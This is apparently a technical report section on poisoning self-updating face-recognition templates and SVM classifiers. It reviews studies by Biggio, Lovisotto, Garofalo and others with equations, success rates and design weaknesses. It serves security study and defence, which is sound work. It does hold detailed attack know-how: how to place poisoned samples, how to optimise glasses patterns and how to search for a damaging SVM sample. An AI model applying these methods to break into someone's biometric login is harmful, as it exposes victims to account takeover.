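*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), a longer account of the same work, describes dropping the oldest sample as essentially equivalent to the ordinary finite window. But dropping the oldest sample is somewhat less secure when the attack is short and the template is small. The oldest samples are the genuine ones from enrolment, so the attacker's first n pictures replace all of them, whereas the ordinary rule only reduces their weight. In the example with n = 10 and D = 2r, if the genuine samples average to the starting point, first acceptance takes 8 samples instead of 10 and full replacement takes 13 instead of 20.

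How far an attacker can shift the template also depends on how often it updates. Barreno and colleagues analyse a learner that retrains in rounds and find that putting all the attack samples into one round is a poor strategy for the attacker. In a single round the system compares every sample with the same template, so each accepted sample is within r of it, and so is the new average. A template that updates once a night can therefore move by at most r each night, however many pictures the attacker shows during the day, while one that updates after every login has no such nightly limit.

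### When the victim keeps logging in

The counts so far are for a template that receives only the attacker's samples. On a phone that its owner unlocks dozens of times a day, genuine samples arrive between the attack samples and move the template back toward the owner's face.

Kloft and Laskov calculated the effect for the finite window. Write ν for the attacker's share of the samples that enter the template. An attack sample moves the template forward by r/n, and a genuine one on average moves it back by 1/n of the distance it has travelled. The two effects balance when the template has moved by

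r × ν/(1 − ν)

On average the template never moves beyond this point. An attacker who supplies 5% of the samples can move it by only 0.05r, and one who supplies 20% can move it by 0.25r. In the example with D = 2r, where first acceptance requires a movement of r, the attacker must supply more than half of all updates. If the attacker supplies two thirds of them and n = 10, the template moves far enough after about 21 updates, 14 of them from the attacker. If the victim supplies none, the attacker needs 10.

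This makes the account of an employee on leave, or any rarely used account, a much better target than a phone in daily use. It also means that the number of attack samples is of little use for judging risk without the number of genuine logins in the same period.

The limit depends on the system accepting every genuine sample however far the template has moved, which the longer account calls a "rather artificial assumption" and later drops. This is too optimistic for faces, because the system rejects more of the victim's logins as the template moves away from the victim, and a rejected sample normally doesn't pull the template back. If the system also updates the template when the user types the passcode after a failed attempt, as Apple's Face ID did, some rejected samples would still pull it back.

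Rejections can also be a sign of poisoning. Kloft and Laskov analysed a system that stops learning when it rejects too many legitimate samples, and found that this significantly reduced the effect of poisoning.

### The experiment on 40 people

For their experiment, Biggio and colleagues used a commercial webcam to take 60 images of each of 40 people, with varied lighting and expressions, in two sessions about two weeks apart. They used ten images of each person to build the features and the template, ten to set that person's thresholds, and forty for testing.

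The features came from principal component analysis (PCA), a method much older than deep networks. PCA finds the main ways the training images differ from the average face and describes a new image by how much of each difference it contains.

The researchers set each user's update threshold at a FAR of 0%, so that no other person's image among those used to set the thresholds could change the template. They set the acceptance threshold at a FAR of 1%. For most users, the login accepted the average stranger's test images about 1% of the time. It refused several rightful users more than half the time.

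The researchers then let each person attack each of the other 39, which gives 1,560 pairs. They measured the attacker's impostor acceptance rate (IAR), which the paper calls the attacker's FAR, and the victim's genuine acceptance rate (GAR), the share of the victim's own attempts that succeed. Under the finite window with n = 10, they found:

| | Before the attack | After 5 attack samples | After 10 attack samples |
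|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker accepted (IAR) | About 1% | 10% to 20% | Close to 50% for most victims |
| Victim accepted (GAR) | Below 50% for several users | Almost unchanged | Significantly lower for most victims, and well below the attacker's rate |

The attack is most worrying after the fifth sample, when the attacker's chance of getting in has risen at least tenfold but the victim has no more trouble logging in than usual. After ten samples, the system accepts the attacker more often than the victim, which gives the victim reason to complain. Biggio and colleagues focused on these early stages because they think that in many settings an attacker could not make more than ten attempts without being caught.

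Most attacks replaced the template completely after 10 to 20 samples. The typical attacker's average face was only one to two times r from the victim's template, by the formula nD/r with n = 10, even though the researchers had chosen r to reject everyone else. PCA features place different people close together, which helps the attack. An extractor that separates people better would increase D relative to r. At D = 5r and n = 10, full replacement would take 50 samples under the finite window and about 1,550 under the infinite one.

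The figures in the table are averages over 39 attackers, and individual pairs can differ widely. For one pair the paper shows in detail, the attacker's IAR was 40% after 10 samples, and full replacement took 20 samples.

Under the infinite window, full replacement took many more samples, as the formula predicts, but the attacker's IAR still rose significantly after only a few, because the earliest samples move the template the most. After five samples, the template has moved by 0.39r, compared with 0.50r under the finite window. After ten, it has moved by 0.67r, compared with 1.00r. The exponential growth in effort protects against complete replacement, but an attacker who needs only occasional success can stop well before that.

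When the researchers repeated the experiment with n = 5, they got almost the same acceptance rates after half as many samples, again as predicted.

### How far the result carries

The simulated attacker knew everything about the system, including the features, the victim's template, both thresholds and the update rule. No genuine samples arrived during the attack. Both conditions favour the attacker, and Biggio and colleagues describe full knowledge as the worst case.

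PCA also made the attack pictures easy to produce. A computer can directly calculate an image for any point between two faces in PCA features, and the calculated pictures looked like faces that gradually changed from the victim into the attacker. Embeddings from a deep network can't be turned back into images this directly, though Lovisotto and colleagues later found another way to poison templates built on deep networks. The paper suggests printing the pictures and holding them up to the camera. Each print would have to pass any liveness check and preserve the small differences on which the attack depends, but the simulation tested neither condition.

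The thresholds were also loose. Each person's thresholds were set using 390 images, ten of each of the other 39 people, which is too few to set a FAR near the 1 in 50,000 in Android's guidance for phones.

Giot (2013) also objects to tests of simple updating, in which every accepted sample changes the template. This lets in many impostor samples, so the tests overstate how well attacks would work against a system that chooses its samples more carefully. Giot cites a two-stage selection method that did better than plain self-updating on fingerprints when a third of the incoming samples came from impostors. However, those impostors were chosen at random, and a sequence designed to look like gradual change may be harder to filter out.

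The experiment's update threshold was so strict that most users' templates never changed when there was no attack. For those users, the update procedure brought no benefit and only gave the attacker a way in. A system that adapts to its users needs a looser update threshold, which gives the attacker a larger r and so fewer steps. The experiment may therefore understate the speed of the attack against a system that uses one threshold for both accepting logins and updating templates, although its weak features and fully informed attacker tend to have the opposite effect.

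### Less knowledge and more templates

Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) addressed several of these limits in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*. They report that the attack also succeeds when the system stores several templates per user, when it compares faces in other ways, and when the attacker knows less.

*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) gives an example of an attacker without full knowledge targeting one victim. The template is the average of the latest five images that passed the update threshold. The attacker doesn't know the victim's template but has a photo of the victim, perhaps from a social network, that is similar enough to pass the threshold and start the attack. The attacker still replaced the template, and the paper shows a sequence of 14 samples. An attacker with full knowledge needed fewer. In both cases, the attacker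 had a high chance of getting in after about half of the samples.

One pair can show that the attack is possible without the template, but not how often it would work. The starting photo is probably the main obstacle, because the attack can't begin unless that photo passes the update threshold, and a strict threshold rejects even most of the user's own images.

In the same example, the victim's GAR fell quickly. Roli and colleagues call this a side effect and note that storing several templates per user reduces it. In the multi-template system Russu describes, the login compares a new face with each stored template, combines the scores, and updates one template if the combined score is high enough. An attacker can then corrupt one template while the others still match the victim.

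Storing several templates instead of a single average is more convenient for the victim but may be less secure. If the system accepts whoever matches the best template, one corrupted template lets the attacker in. The victim notices nothing, because the repeated refusals that are the most visible sign of an attack on a single average no longer occur. If the system instead averages the scores, the attacker probably has to corrupt more than one template. The number of templates is therefore a poor guide to exposure unless the designer also knows how the system combines their scores.

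### The trade-off between adaptation and security

The attack moves the template by the same means as an honest change of appearance. Suppose that a user grows a beard that shifts their face by a fixed distance, still within the update threshold. Under the finite window with n = 10, the template covers 65% of that distance after ten logins. Under the infinite window, the answer depends on how long the account has existed, and so does the attacker's effort. The attack rows below again assume D = 2r and equal thresholds:

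| | Finite window, n = 10 | Infinite window, 10 samples so far | Infinite window, 110 samples so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the change covered after 10 genuine logins | 65% | 50% | 8% |
| Attack samples to first acceptance | 10 | 19 | 190 |
| Attack samples to full replacement | 20 | 68 | 706 |

An infinite-window template built from 110 samples is hard to poison mainly because each new sample barely changes it, so it adapts to real changes in the user's face nearly as slowly as it does to the attacker's samples. Biggio and colleagues conclude that more adaptive update rules can be more vulnerable, and that designers have to balance adaptability and security.

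A new infinite-window account is only moderately protected. Protection grows with genuine use, so an attacker has the best chance of success soon after enrolment.

The update threshold offers another way to strike the balance. A strict threshold helps with either window, but far more with the infinite one. If the acceptance distance is fixed at R and the attacker is 2R away, the template has to move by R before the attacker gets in. With n = 10 and an update distance of R, this takes 10 samples under the finite window and 19 under the infinite one. Halving the update distance raises the numbers to 20 and 68, and halving it again raises them to 40 and about 560.

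*Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* describes very strict update thresholds as the normal choice for self-updating templates, whereas Lovisotto and colleagues reported a shared threshold. With either choice, the system compares each sample only with the latest template, so a sequence of small steps can pass every check and still end at another person's face. Comparing the template with an earlier version can catch this. Russu describes a defence called template sanitisation, which restores an older template when the current one has moved too far.

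### Which systems are exposed

A login whose template never changes after enrolment is not exposed to this attack at all. One that updates is exposed to the extent that the following conditions hold:

- **A face match alone permits an update.** If the system requires a PIN or password before each update, the attacker has to know that too.
- **New samples keep their weight.** A finite window with a small n is the easiest to move. An infinite window gives real protection only after many genuine samples.
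- **The update threshold is loose compared with the distance between people.** The ratio D/r determines the number of steps, so a weak feature extractor and a generous threshold have the same effect.
- **The attacker can return to the camera several times.** Even the weak system in the experiment took about five successful samples to raise the attacker's chances to 10% to 20%. Each picture also has to get past any liveness check, and failed attempts may trigger a PIN request.
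- **The victim logs in rarely during the attack.** Under the finite window, an attacker who supplies only a small share of the updates can never move the template far.
- **The attacker has a good starting photo and can predict the features.** Full knowledge of the template shortens the attack, but the 2013 work indicates that the attacker can do without it.
- **The system never compares the template with an earlier version.** Without that check, it has no record of how far the small steps have taken it.

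## Adding an attacker's face to a modern template

An attack that replaces the victim's template tends not to last. The system starts rejecting the victim, who enrols again, and the new template contains nothing of the attacker. In *Biometric Backdoors*, a peer-reviewed 2020 conference paper, Lovisotto and colleagues therefore aim to make the system accept the attacker as well as the victim, and they call the result a biometric backdoor. The victim has no reason to complain or re-enrol. The backdoor's trigger is the attacker's own face, so the attacker can return months later without a disguise.

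They also replaced the old PCA features with deep networks, and the calculated pictures with something an attacker could in principle wear.

### Whether a photo would be enough

The main objection to any attack of this kind is that someone who can get past the camera's checks with a photo of the victim doesn't need to poison anything. Lovisotto and colleagues themselves raise this objection against the earlier attacks by Biggio and by Garofalo, which assume that the system accepts freely manipulated pictures. An attacker who could get such pictures accepted could log in at any time with a print of the victim's face.

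They reply first by restricting the attacker, who can't feed image files into the system and has to stand in front of the camera. The attacker can alter only their own appearance, using coloured eyeglass frames like those Sharif and colleagues tested. A live face behind glasses should pass some checks that would catch a printed photo or a screen. They also reply that poisoning gives the attacker lasting access without any disguise, which a photo doesn't.

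The first part works for a login with an ordinary colour camera and a liveness check, but less well for the phones the study is meant to cover. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, Face ID matches depth information that prints and flat photos lack. A photo of the owner is therefore not enough, and coloured frames are also less useful because colours change the depth of a face very little. The networks in the study used only colour images.

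The second part is true but limited. The study uses the same threshold for accepting a login and updating the template, so every attacker sample that enters the template is also a successful login. Poisoning therefore adds nothing for an attacker who wants to commit only a single theft.

Poisoning helps an attacker who wants to return many times, or who can wear odd glasses once without being noticed but not every day. However, each poisoning step requires a new pair of glasses, whereas plain impersonation can reuse one good pair. An attacker who wants only five visits is better off with plain impersonation if poisoning takes ten steps, but if it takes one or two, poisoning is worthwhile almost at once. The number of steps depends mainly on how the system compares a face with its template.

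### The intermediate samples

The attacker starts with one photo of the victim that the system would accept but that is not one of the samples in the template. In the main experiment, the attacker also knows the feature extractor, the matching rule and the update threshold. The stored samples remain secret, so the attacker can't calculate the exact boundary of acceptance.

A program then searches for frame colours that move the attacker's embedding towards that of the victim's photo, and saves the intermediate versions. The attacker first submits a version that the system barely accepts as the victim. Adding this sample to the template moves the acceptance boundary slightly towards the attacker, so the system may then accept a less altered version. If the system rejects a sample, the attacker goes back to a version closer to the victim. The attack ends when the system accepts at least half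 of the attacker's images without glasses.

Rejected samples are a serious problem for the attacker. Face ID, for example, asks for the PIN after five failed attempts. Lovisotto and colleagues reduced rejections by first running the attack on ten other attacker–victim pairs, with no limit on failures, and recording how much the accepted samples had been altered and how far they were from the known photo. For new victims, they chose samples with similar values. The system accepted 79% of these samples with FaceNet, 82% with ResNet-50 and 83% with VGG16. This works because deep networks tend to separate different people by similar distances, so results from a few victims are a fair guide to others.

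### The experiment with 1,000 pairs

The researchers used photos of 500 people from VGGFace2, a public collection. They used 100 of the people to set the thresholds and divided the other 400 equally into attackers and victims. They then drew 1,000 random attacker-victim pairs and used the same pairs for all three networks. Each victim's template began with ten samples and, under the infinite-window rule, grew by one with every accepted sample.

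They compared three matching rules: the distance to the average of the stored samples, the distance to the nearest one, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns its boundary from the victim's samples alone, without examples of other people. In the results below, every stored sample has equal weight. Success means that the system accepts more than half of the attacker's undisguised images, and the number of attempts includes those that the system refused:

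| Network and matching rule | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, average | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| FaceNet, nearest sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| FaceNet, one-class SVM | 6% | 35% | 81% |
| VGG16, average | 4% | 19% | 85% |
| VGG16, nearest sample | 61% | 98% | 100% |
| VGG16, one-class SVM | 9% | 42% | 94% |
| ResNet-50, average | 2% | 20% | 97% |
| ResNet-50, nearest sample | 38% | 95% | 96% |
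| ResNet-50, one-class SVM | 9% | 54% | 87% |

After three attempts, the attack's success depends far more on the matching rule than on the network. With FaceNet, the attack is ten times as likely to have succeeded under the nearest-sample rule as under the average. Most of this difference has gone by the tenth attempt, so using the average mainly benefits systems that limit an attacker to a few attempts.

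An attacker who succeeds by this definition may still be refused in up to half of their login attempts. That is hardly an obstacle on a phone that allows five attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker accepted half the time would have a 97% chance of getting in within five.

### Why one sample can be enough

In the toy login with an acceptance distance of 0.80, the stranger's face was 1.02 from the template. When the template was an average of ten samples, the stranger needed three pictures to get in. Under the nearest-sample rule, one picture placed 0.80 from the template in the stranger's direction is 0.22 from the stranger's face. The system stores that picture, compares the stranger with it at the next login and lets them in. The nine or ten genuine samples don't affect the decision, because the rule ignores all but the nearest.

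The same happens when the two people are 2r apart, with r again the threshold for both login and update. One sample at a distance of r from the victim's samples is also at a distance of r from the attacker, which is just close enough. With an infinite window and every sample placed perfectly on the line between the two faces, the numbers of accepted samples before the attacker first gets in are:

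| Distance between the two people | Average of samples, 10 at enrolment | Nearest stored sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5r | 7 | 1 |
| 2r | 19 | 1 |
| 3r | 68 | 2 |
| 5r | About 560 | 4 |

Under the nearest-sample rule, each accepted sample can extend the accepted region by a further r, however many genuine samples the template holds, so a long history of genuine logins gives no protection. Such a history does give a lot of protection under the averaging rule. At 1.5r, poisoning a template with 110 genuine samples would take 72 attack samples instead of 7.

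A rough calculation suggests 1.5r is a realistic distance for the experiment. The study scales each of ResNet-50's lists of numbers to a length of one. Two lists with nothing in common are at right angles, which puts them about 1.41 apart. The threshold r for the average was 0.923, so a stranger would be about 1.5r away. The attacker would then need seven accepted samples, or between eight and nine attempts if the system accepts 82% of them. This agrees well with the measured success rates of 20% after three attempts and 97% after ten.

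Under the nearest-sample rule, the first accepted sample should then be enough for the attack to succeed almost every time. With FaceNet, however, the first attempt succeeded in only 40% of pairs. If the system accepted about 79% of first attempts, roughly half of the accepted samples were enough. This is probably because glasses can bring the attacker's embedding near the victim's but can't place it exactly on the line between the two.

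Lovisotto and colleagues also tested a weighting that favours recent samples, which a designer might want for a user whose face is changing. When the template is an average of eleven samples spaced evenly on their weighting curve, the newest gets 18% of the total weight instead of 9%. After three attack samples, the attacker's share is about 45% instead of 23%. For FaceNet with the average, the weighting raised the attack's success rate after three attempts from 9% to 55%. Under the nearest-sample rule, it raised success after a single attempt from 40% to 86%. With the one-class SVM, it helped the attacker early on but lowered success after ten attempts from 81% to 73%.

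The simulation leaves out genuine logins between the attack samples. These logins would slow the attack under the averaging rule but make no difference under the nearest-sample rule.

### Why the victim notices nothing

Throughout the attack, the researchers measured how often the system rejected the victim and how often it accepted people other than the attacker and the victim. Both rates changed very little on average. False acceptances rose slightly with the one-class SVM, possibly because its simple boundary had to widen in several directions to include the new samples. In the notes published with the code, Lovisotto and Eberz write that the victim can still use the system without being rejected. This slightly overstates the results, because even a system that hasn't been attacked sometimes rejects its user.

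Under the nearest-sample rule with equal weights, this result follows because the genuine samples stay in the template. Any face close enough to one of them before the attack is still close enough afterwards, so adding samples can only let more people in.

The template can accept both the attacker and the victim's average face if the two people aren't too far apart. If they are 2r apart, the victim's average face is at the edge of the accepted region when the attacker is first accepted. At 1.5r, the template has to move only 0.5r to accept the attacker, which leaves the victim's average face well within the threshold.

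Lovisotto and colleagues report that in the earlier attack by Biggio and colleagues, the system rejected the victim more than 40% of the time after five attack samples and more than 90% of the time after ten. They attribute the difference to the template, which held five samples instead of ten and discarded old ones as new ones arrived.

Discarding samples is therefore bad for the victim during the attack but may help afterwards. If the system drops its oldest samples and the victim logs in every day, the attack samples eventually disappear too, unless the attacker returns often enough to renew them. The claim of long-term access depends on a template that keeps every sample. Lovisotto and colleagues chose that rule because they considered it similar to how Face ID and Siri, Apple's voice assistant, update their templates. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) confirms that the phone stores data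 from some unlock attempts if they seem useful for later matching, and Apple describes the same practice in guidance written after phones could recognise masked faces.

### When the attacker doesn't know the network

An attacker who doesn't have the system's network can prepare the samples on a substitute. Lovisotto and colleagues tested this with their three networks and a second version of FaceNet, trained on a different set of photos. After ten attempts, the success rate ranged from 5% to 30%, depending on the pair of networks and the matching rule. The average over all combinations was about 14%, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the right network. That is about a sixfold drop on average, though the researchers describe it as tenfold in most cases.

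The attack failed in 85% of pairs because the program never found a sample that the target system would accept, and in only 2% because the system accepted some samples but too few. The first impersonation is therefore the hard part for this attacker, and one who manages it will usually manage the poisoning. The matching rule matters little here because it determines how fast the attack proceeds but can't help an attacker who never gets a first sample accepted.

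The tests behind these figures favoured the attacker, because the method for choosing samples was always tuned on the target system, using its network and matching rule, with no penalty for failed attempts. Someone who knows nothing about the system and has no copy to practise on would probably do worse. This caveat is fairly minor for a phone, because anyone can buy the same model and enrol volunteers on it, although practising on ten pairs with real glasses would be a lot of work. It is much more serious for a company's private door system.

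A vendor can't easily predict how well its network would resist an attack. Samples made on the original FaceNet succeeded in 22% to 27% of attacks on the version trained on different photos, but samples made on that version succeeded in only 9% to 14% of attacks on the original. A network's ordinary error rate was only weakly related to its vulnerability.

### How close this is to a real camera

The researchers digitally added the attack's glasses frames to existing photos, so nobody wore them. The frames covered 8.59% of the image on average, and the attacker faced forward in every photo. The program favoured printable patterns, but the researchers didn't print any, and the experiment included no camera or liveness check. The success rates therefore come from a simulation, although the attack was designed with a physical attacker in mind.

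Lovisotto and colleagues point out that poisoning needs finer control than plain impersonation, because the exact distance between samples affects the outcome. The eyeglasses experiment by Sharif and colleagues, in which people wore printed frames, therefore shows that one step of this attack sometimes works, but not that the whole attack would.

The thresholds also favoured the attacker. The researchers set them at the EER, where FaceNet accepts several hundred times as many strangers as Android's guidance allows. A stricter threshold would protect the average more than the nearest-sample rule. If ResNet-50's threshold fell from 0.923 to 0.60, an unrelated stranger would be about 2.4r away. The attacker would then need about 31 accepted samples under the average but still only two under the nearest-sample rule. But under either rule, the glasses would have to bring the attacker much closer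 to the victim before the first sample could pass, and the study didn't measure how often they could do that.

A real phone has accidentally ended up with a template that accepts two people. *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (MacRumors, 2017) describes an iPhone X that at first refused its owner's brother. After several failed attempts, each followed by the passcode, the phone began to accept both brothers. This was not an attack, since anyone who knows the passcode can already unlock the phone, and the brothers looked alike. But it suggests that a product with a depth sensor can learn a second face through template updates and still recognise the first.

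### Later work

As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no published replication or physical test of the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues. *Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a review of biometric logins, lists attacks on template updates as a separate category but describes only two, the Lovisotto attack and one on fingerprints. The fingerprint attack reduced the system's performance by 42.86%.

Research since 2021 has concentrated on enrolment, where the attacker needs only one chance to add a bad sample. *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition* (2021) describes a digital attack in which an image with a small amount of added noise matches several people once it is enrolled. Two studies from 2024 used real cameras and commercial products, which fills part of the gap that the 2020 simulation left.

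In *UniID*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had an insider enrol with a printed patch on the eyebrow and nose. The patch moves the stored embedding to a point between the insider and one or more accomplices, all of whom can then log in without disguise. Lovisotto and colleagues sought the same outcome through a series of updates. This attack needs only one enrolment, but it requires a cooperative insider. In tests with 20 volunteers, it succeeded for one accomplice in 87% of cases on Face++ and 86% on ArcSoft, both commercial systems. The rates fell to 41% and 47% for two accomplices at once, and to at most 2% for three or more. A stored embedding can evidently match two people at a vendor's recommended threshold, but not many more.

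The attack's success rate fell to nearly 10% in a bright room. Both commercial systems used ordinary colour images. Strict thresholds are a defence, but at the strictest one Wu and colleagues tried, the network rejected nearly 40% of genuine users.

In the other study, *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the insider enrolled while wearing a printed patch that hides the features a network relies on most, chiefly around the eyes. Anyone who later wears the same patch resembles the stored face. The attackers therefore need the patch at every visit, but the researchers don't need photos of them in advance. Five volunteers enrolled and five others attacked, which gave 25 pairs. When the insiders enrolled in front of a camera, the attack succeeded in 96% of pairs against both ArcSoft and Face++, but in only 32% against Tencent's service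 and 8% against Huawei's.

Chen and colleagues also tested three commercial recognition devices with liveness checks, allowing each attacker up to three adjustments of the patch. One device accepted all 25 pairs and another accepted five. For the third, the paper gives both 42% and 13 out of 25, which is 52%. When the attackers also wore a face mask, all three devices accepted every pair, because the mask hid most of the remaining differences between people. This is the best evidence so far that a printed object on a live face can pass a commercial liveness check, which Lovisotto and colleagues assumed but didn't test.

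The systems in both studies compare a visitor with everybody enrolled and pick a match. This is identification as defined in this report, although both studies use the term "face authentication". Office doors typically work this way, so an accomplice at one doesn't have to claim the insider's name.

*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) proposes attacking the liveness check itself, by poisoning its training data to create a backdoor that only the attacker can use. This doesn't change the template, but an attacker who succeeded could use a photo instead of poisoned updates.

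### Which designs are most at risk

The most vulnerable login system compares a face with the nearest stored sample, updates after every successful match without asking for a PIN, and never discards a sample. A single successful impersonation may give an attacker permanent access, and the victim would see no sign of trouble. A system that compares a face with the average of its stored samples is almost as easy to poison if it gives recent samples extra weight. With equal weights, averaging mainly slows the attack, so it must be combined with a limit on attempts or a long history of genuine logins.

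All of this requires the attacker to pass as the victim at least once. That is easiest when the camera records only colour, the threshold is loose, the system tolerates unusual glasses or patches, and the attacker knows the network or has a copy of the product to practise on. A depth sensor makes it harder, but nobody has measured how much harder for this attack.

Switching off template updates removes this risk, but a dishonest insider can still enrol a face that matches two people if the door system lets users upload their own photo or enrol alone in front of the device. Unsupervised enrolment seems to be common. Of the 52 users Wu and colleagues surveyed, about 85% said nobody had supervised theirs.

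## Corrupting the classifier trained for one user

Some face login systems train a small classifier on each user's embeddings instead of comparing a new face directly with stored samples. When the classifier retrains, a poisoned sample can move the boundary between acceptance and refusal. Garofalo and colleagues attacked such a system, which used a support vector machine (SVM) as the classifier.

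### How one mislabelled sample moves the boundary

A two-class SVM learns from samples of the user, labelled +1, and samples of other people, labelled −1. In its simplest, linear form it gives an embedding x the score

f(x) = w · x + b

where w holds one weight for each number in the embedding and b is a constant. The system accepts x if the score is positive. Training aims to give each of the user's samples a score of at least 1 and everyone else's a score of at most −1, while keeping the weights small. Small weights leave a wide gap, the margin, between the two groups. A sample that falls short of its target adds a penalty called the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × f(x)), where y is the sample's label. Training minimises

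½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and C sets the price of errors.

Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers and that C is 1. The user's samples are (4, 0) and (4, 2), and two strangers' samples are (0, 0) and (0, 2). The boundary is then a vertical line halfway between them, where the first number is 2. A third stranger's sample, at (1, 1), is then added to the training data with the user's label. If the boundary stayed where it is, the quantity the SVM minimizes would be 1.625, nearly all of it from the mislabelled sample. Moving the line to 1, halfway to the first two strangers' samples, lowers that quantity to 1.5, the lowest possible, so the SVM moves it.

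The attacker can do better by choosing the position of the sample. In the table below, the sample moves along the line between the two groups, and the SVM retrains each time. The last two columns concern another stranger, at (0.75, 1), who is not in the training data:

| First number of the mislabelled sample | Boundary after retraining | Stranger's hinge loss | Stranger accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
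| No such sample | 2.00 | 0.38 | No |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | No |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | No |
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 1.05 | Yes |
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.94 | No |
| 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.83 | No |

The odd sample moves the boundary furthest when it is placed at about 1.41. To the left of that point, the SVM minimizes its objective by incurring part of the penalty for the sample, and to the right, it can give the sample a score of 1 with a smaller shift in the boundary.

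### Searching for the most damaging sample

In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, automated this search. The attacker needs a set of labelled validation samples that are not in the training data. Write c for the attack sample and f_c for the SVM trained on the original data plus c. The attacker looks for the c that maximises

L(c) = sum over the validation samples of max(0, 1 − y × f_c(x))

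The attacker fixes the label of c in advance and changes only its position.

This is hard because f_c is itself the result of a minimisation. Each new position of c requires retraining, which can change the influence of every other training sample. Trying ten values for each number in a 128-number embedding would take 10^128 retrainings. The loss can also have several peaks, and a search that always moves uphill may stop at a low one.

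Biggio and colleagues found a way to calculate which direction increases the loss without retraining for every possible move. A trained SVM divides its samples into three groups. Samples beyond the margin have no influence on the boundary, those exactly on the margin have some, and those inside it or on the wrong side have the maximum, C. As long as no sample changes group, the solution varies smoothly with c, and a set of linear equations gives the change. The program takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, updates the SVM, calculates the direction again and repeats until the loss stops rising. The steps have to be small because the calculation fails when a sample changes group. In the toy example this happens at 1.41, so a large step from 1.2 could skip the peak.

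The search starts with a copy of a training sample from one class, relabelled as the other. If that copy already fits its new label too well, it has no influence and the search can't begin.

They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show in detail, one attack image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The 2–5% error already includes the effect of one randomly mislabelled image, so the rise comes from choosing the image's content. Adding more attack images raised the error further, though the results varied widely between runs.

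The SVM that classified digits took pixels as input, so the computed attack sample was already an image. A face login's classifier is trained on embeddings, so the attacker also has to find an image that produces the right embedding.

### A classifier that learns only from the user

A phone has plenty of samples of its owner but may have none of the people it should refuse. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, designed the one-class SVM for such cases. It uses the origin, the point where every number is zero, in place of a second group of samples. Its rule is to accept x if w · x is at least ρ, and training minimises

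½‖w‖² − ρ + (sum of the shortfalls) / (νn)

where n is the number of training samples, a shortfall is the amount by which a training sample's score falls below ρ, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is a setting between 0 and 1.

In the linear form, w is a weighted average of the training embeddings. No weight can exceed 1/(νn), and every outlier, meaning a training sample left outside the boundary, has exactly this maximum weight. Because the weights add up to one, there can be at most νn outliers. This is why Schölkopf and colleagues describe ν as an upper limit on the share of outliers. A longer report, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999), describes the aim as using ν to limit the probability that a new sample from the same source falls outside the boundary.

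A higher ν lets the SVM exclude more of the user's own samples and draw a tighter boundary, so it should reject the user more often and accept strangers less often.

In presenting his results, Garofalo writes that a higher ν means fewer accepted strangers and more refusals of the user, which agrees with the definition of ν and with his measurements. With 30 training images, raising ν from 0.05 to 0.20 cut the FAR after an attack from 43.6% to 2.3%. But in describing his system, he writes the reverse. A designer who relied on that description would lower ν to improve security and make the classifier easier to poison.

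The limit on the weights also suggests why a low ν is dangerous. With 30 genuine samples, one attack sample and a ν of 0.05, the attack sample can have up to 65% of the total weight. It would get about half if the genuine samples were nearly identical. At a ν of 0.20, the limit is 16%. Schölkopf and colleagues observed something similar in a two-dimensional example, where a few stray points had almost no effect at a high ν but could no longer be ignored at a ν of 0.1.

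### The attack on face embeddings

According to the thesis, the face experiments extracted features with OpenFace, an open-source library that produces embeddings of 128 numbers and follows the training method of FaceNet. Garofalo used about 5,000 photos of 46 people from a public collection of celebrity pictures found on the web.

He first tried a two-class SVM on the two people with the most photos, using 15 training images of each. The best single attack sample caused about ten errors in 265 validation photos, or roughly 4%. Poisoning up to 15% of a 50-image training set raised the error to 14%. A classifier trained on only two people is a poor model of a login, because it has to label anyone else as one of those two.

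For the one-class SVM, he kept one user throughout and tested the login against nine other people at a time, in five different batches. The program started from 15 randomly chosen photos and kept the best result. The table shows six of the 16 settings he tried, with averages over all batches on the photos that guided the attack. The total error on held-back photos of the same people was within one percentage point of these figures after the attack. The largest possible weight follows from the formula above:

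| ν | Training images | Largest weight of one attack sample | Total error before | Total error after | FAR before | FAR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 65% | 3.5% | 41.0% | 0.7% | 43.6% |
| 0.10 | 30 | 32% | 3.1% | 23.2% | 0.4% | 22.9% |
| 0.05 | 90 | 22% | 2.2% | 15.8% | 1.6% | 16.2% |
| 0.10 | 50 | 20% | 2.3% | 9.8% | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.20 | 30 | 16% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
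| 0.20 | 90 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The damage falls as the largest possible weight falls, and the other ten settings fit this pattern almost perfectly. The product of ν and the number of training images seems to account for most of the difference, though the thesis treats them as two separate influences. Choosing the sample carefully also mattered, since adding the starting sample without refining it raised the total error to only 8.9% in the weakest setting.

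The program produces an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and Garofalo then had to find an image with nearly the same one. He started from an ordinary photo of the user and made small random changes to square patches, keeping the changes that brought the photo's embedding closer to the computed one. This method requires running photos through the network but no knowledge of its internals. In Garofalo's one-class example, the computed embedding raised the error to 23% and the image raised it to 21%. A person checking the training images would still see the right face in the altered photo. Garofalo didn't print the altered images or show them to a camera.

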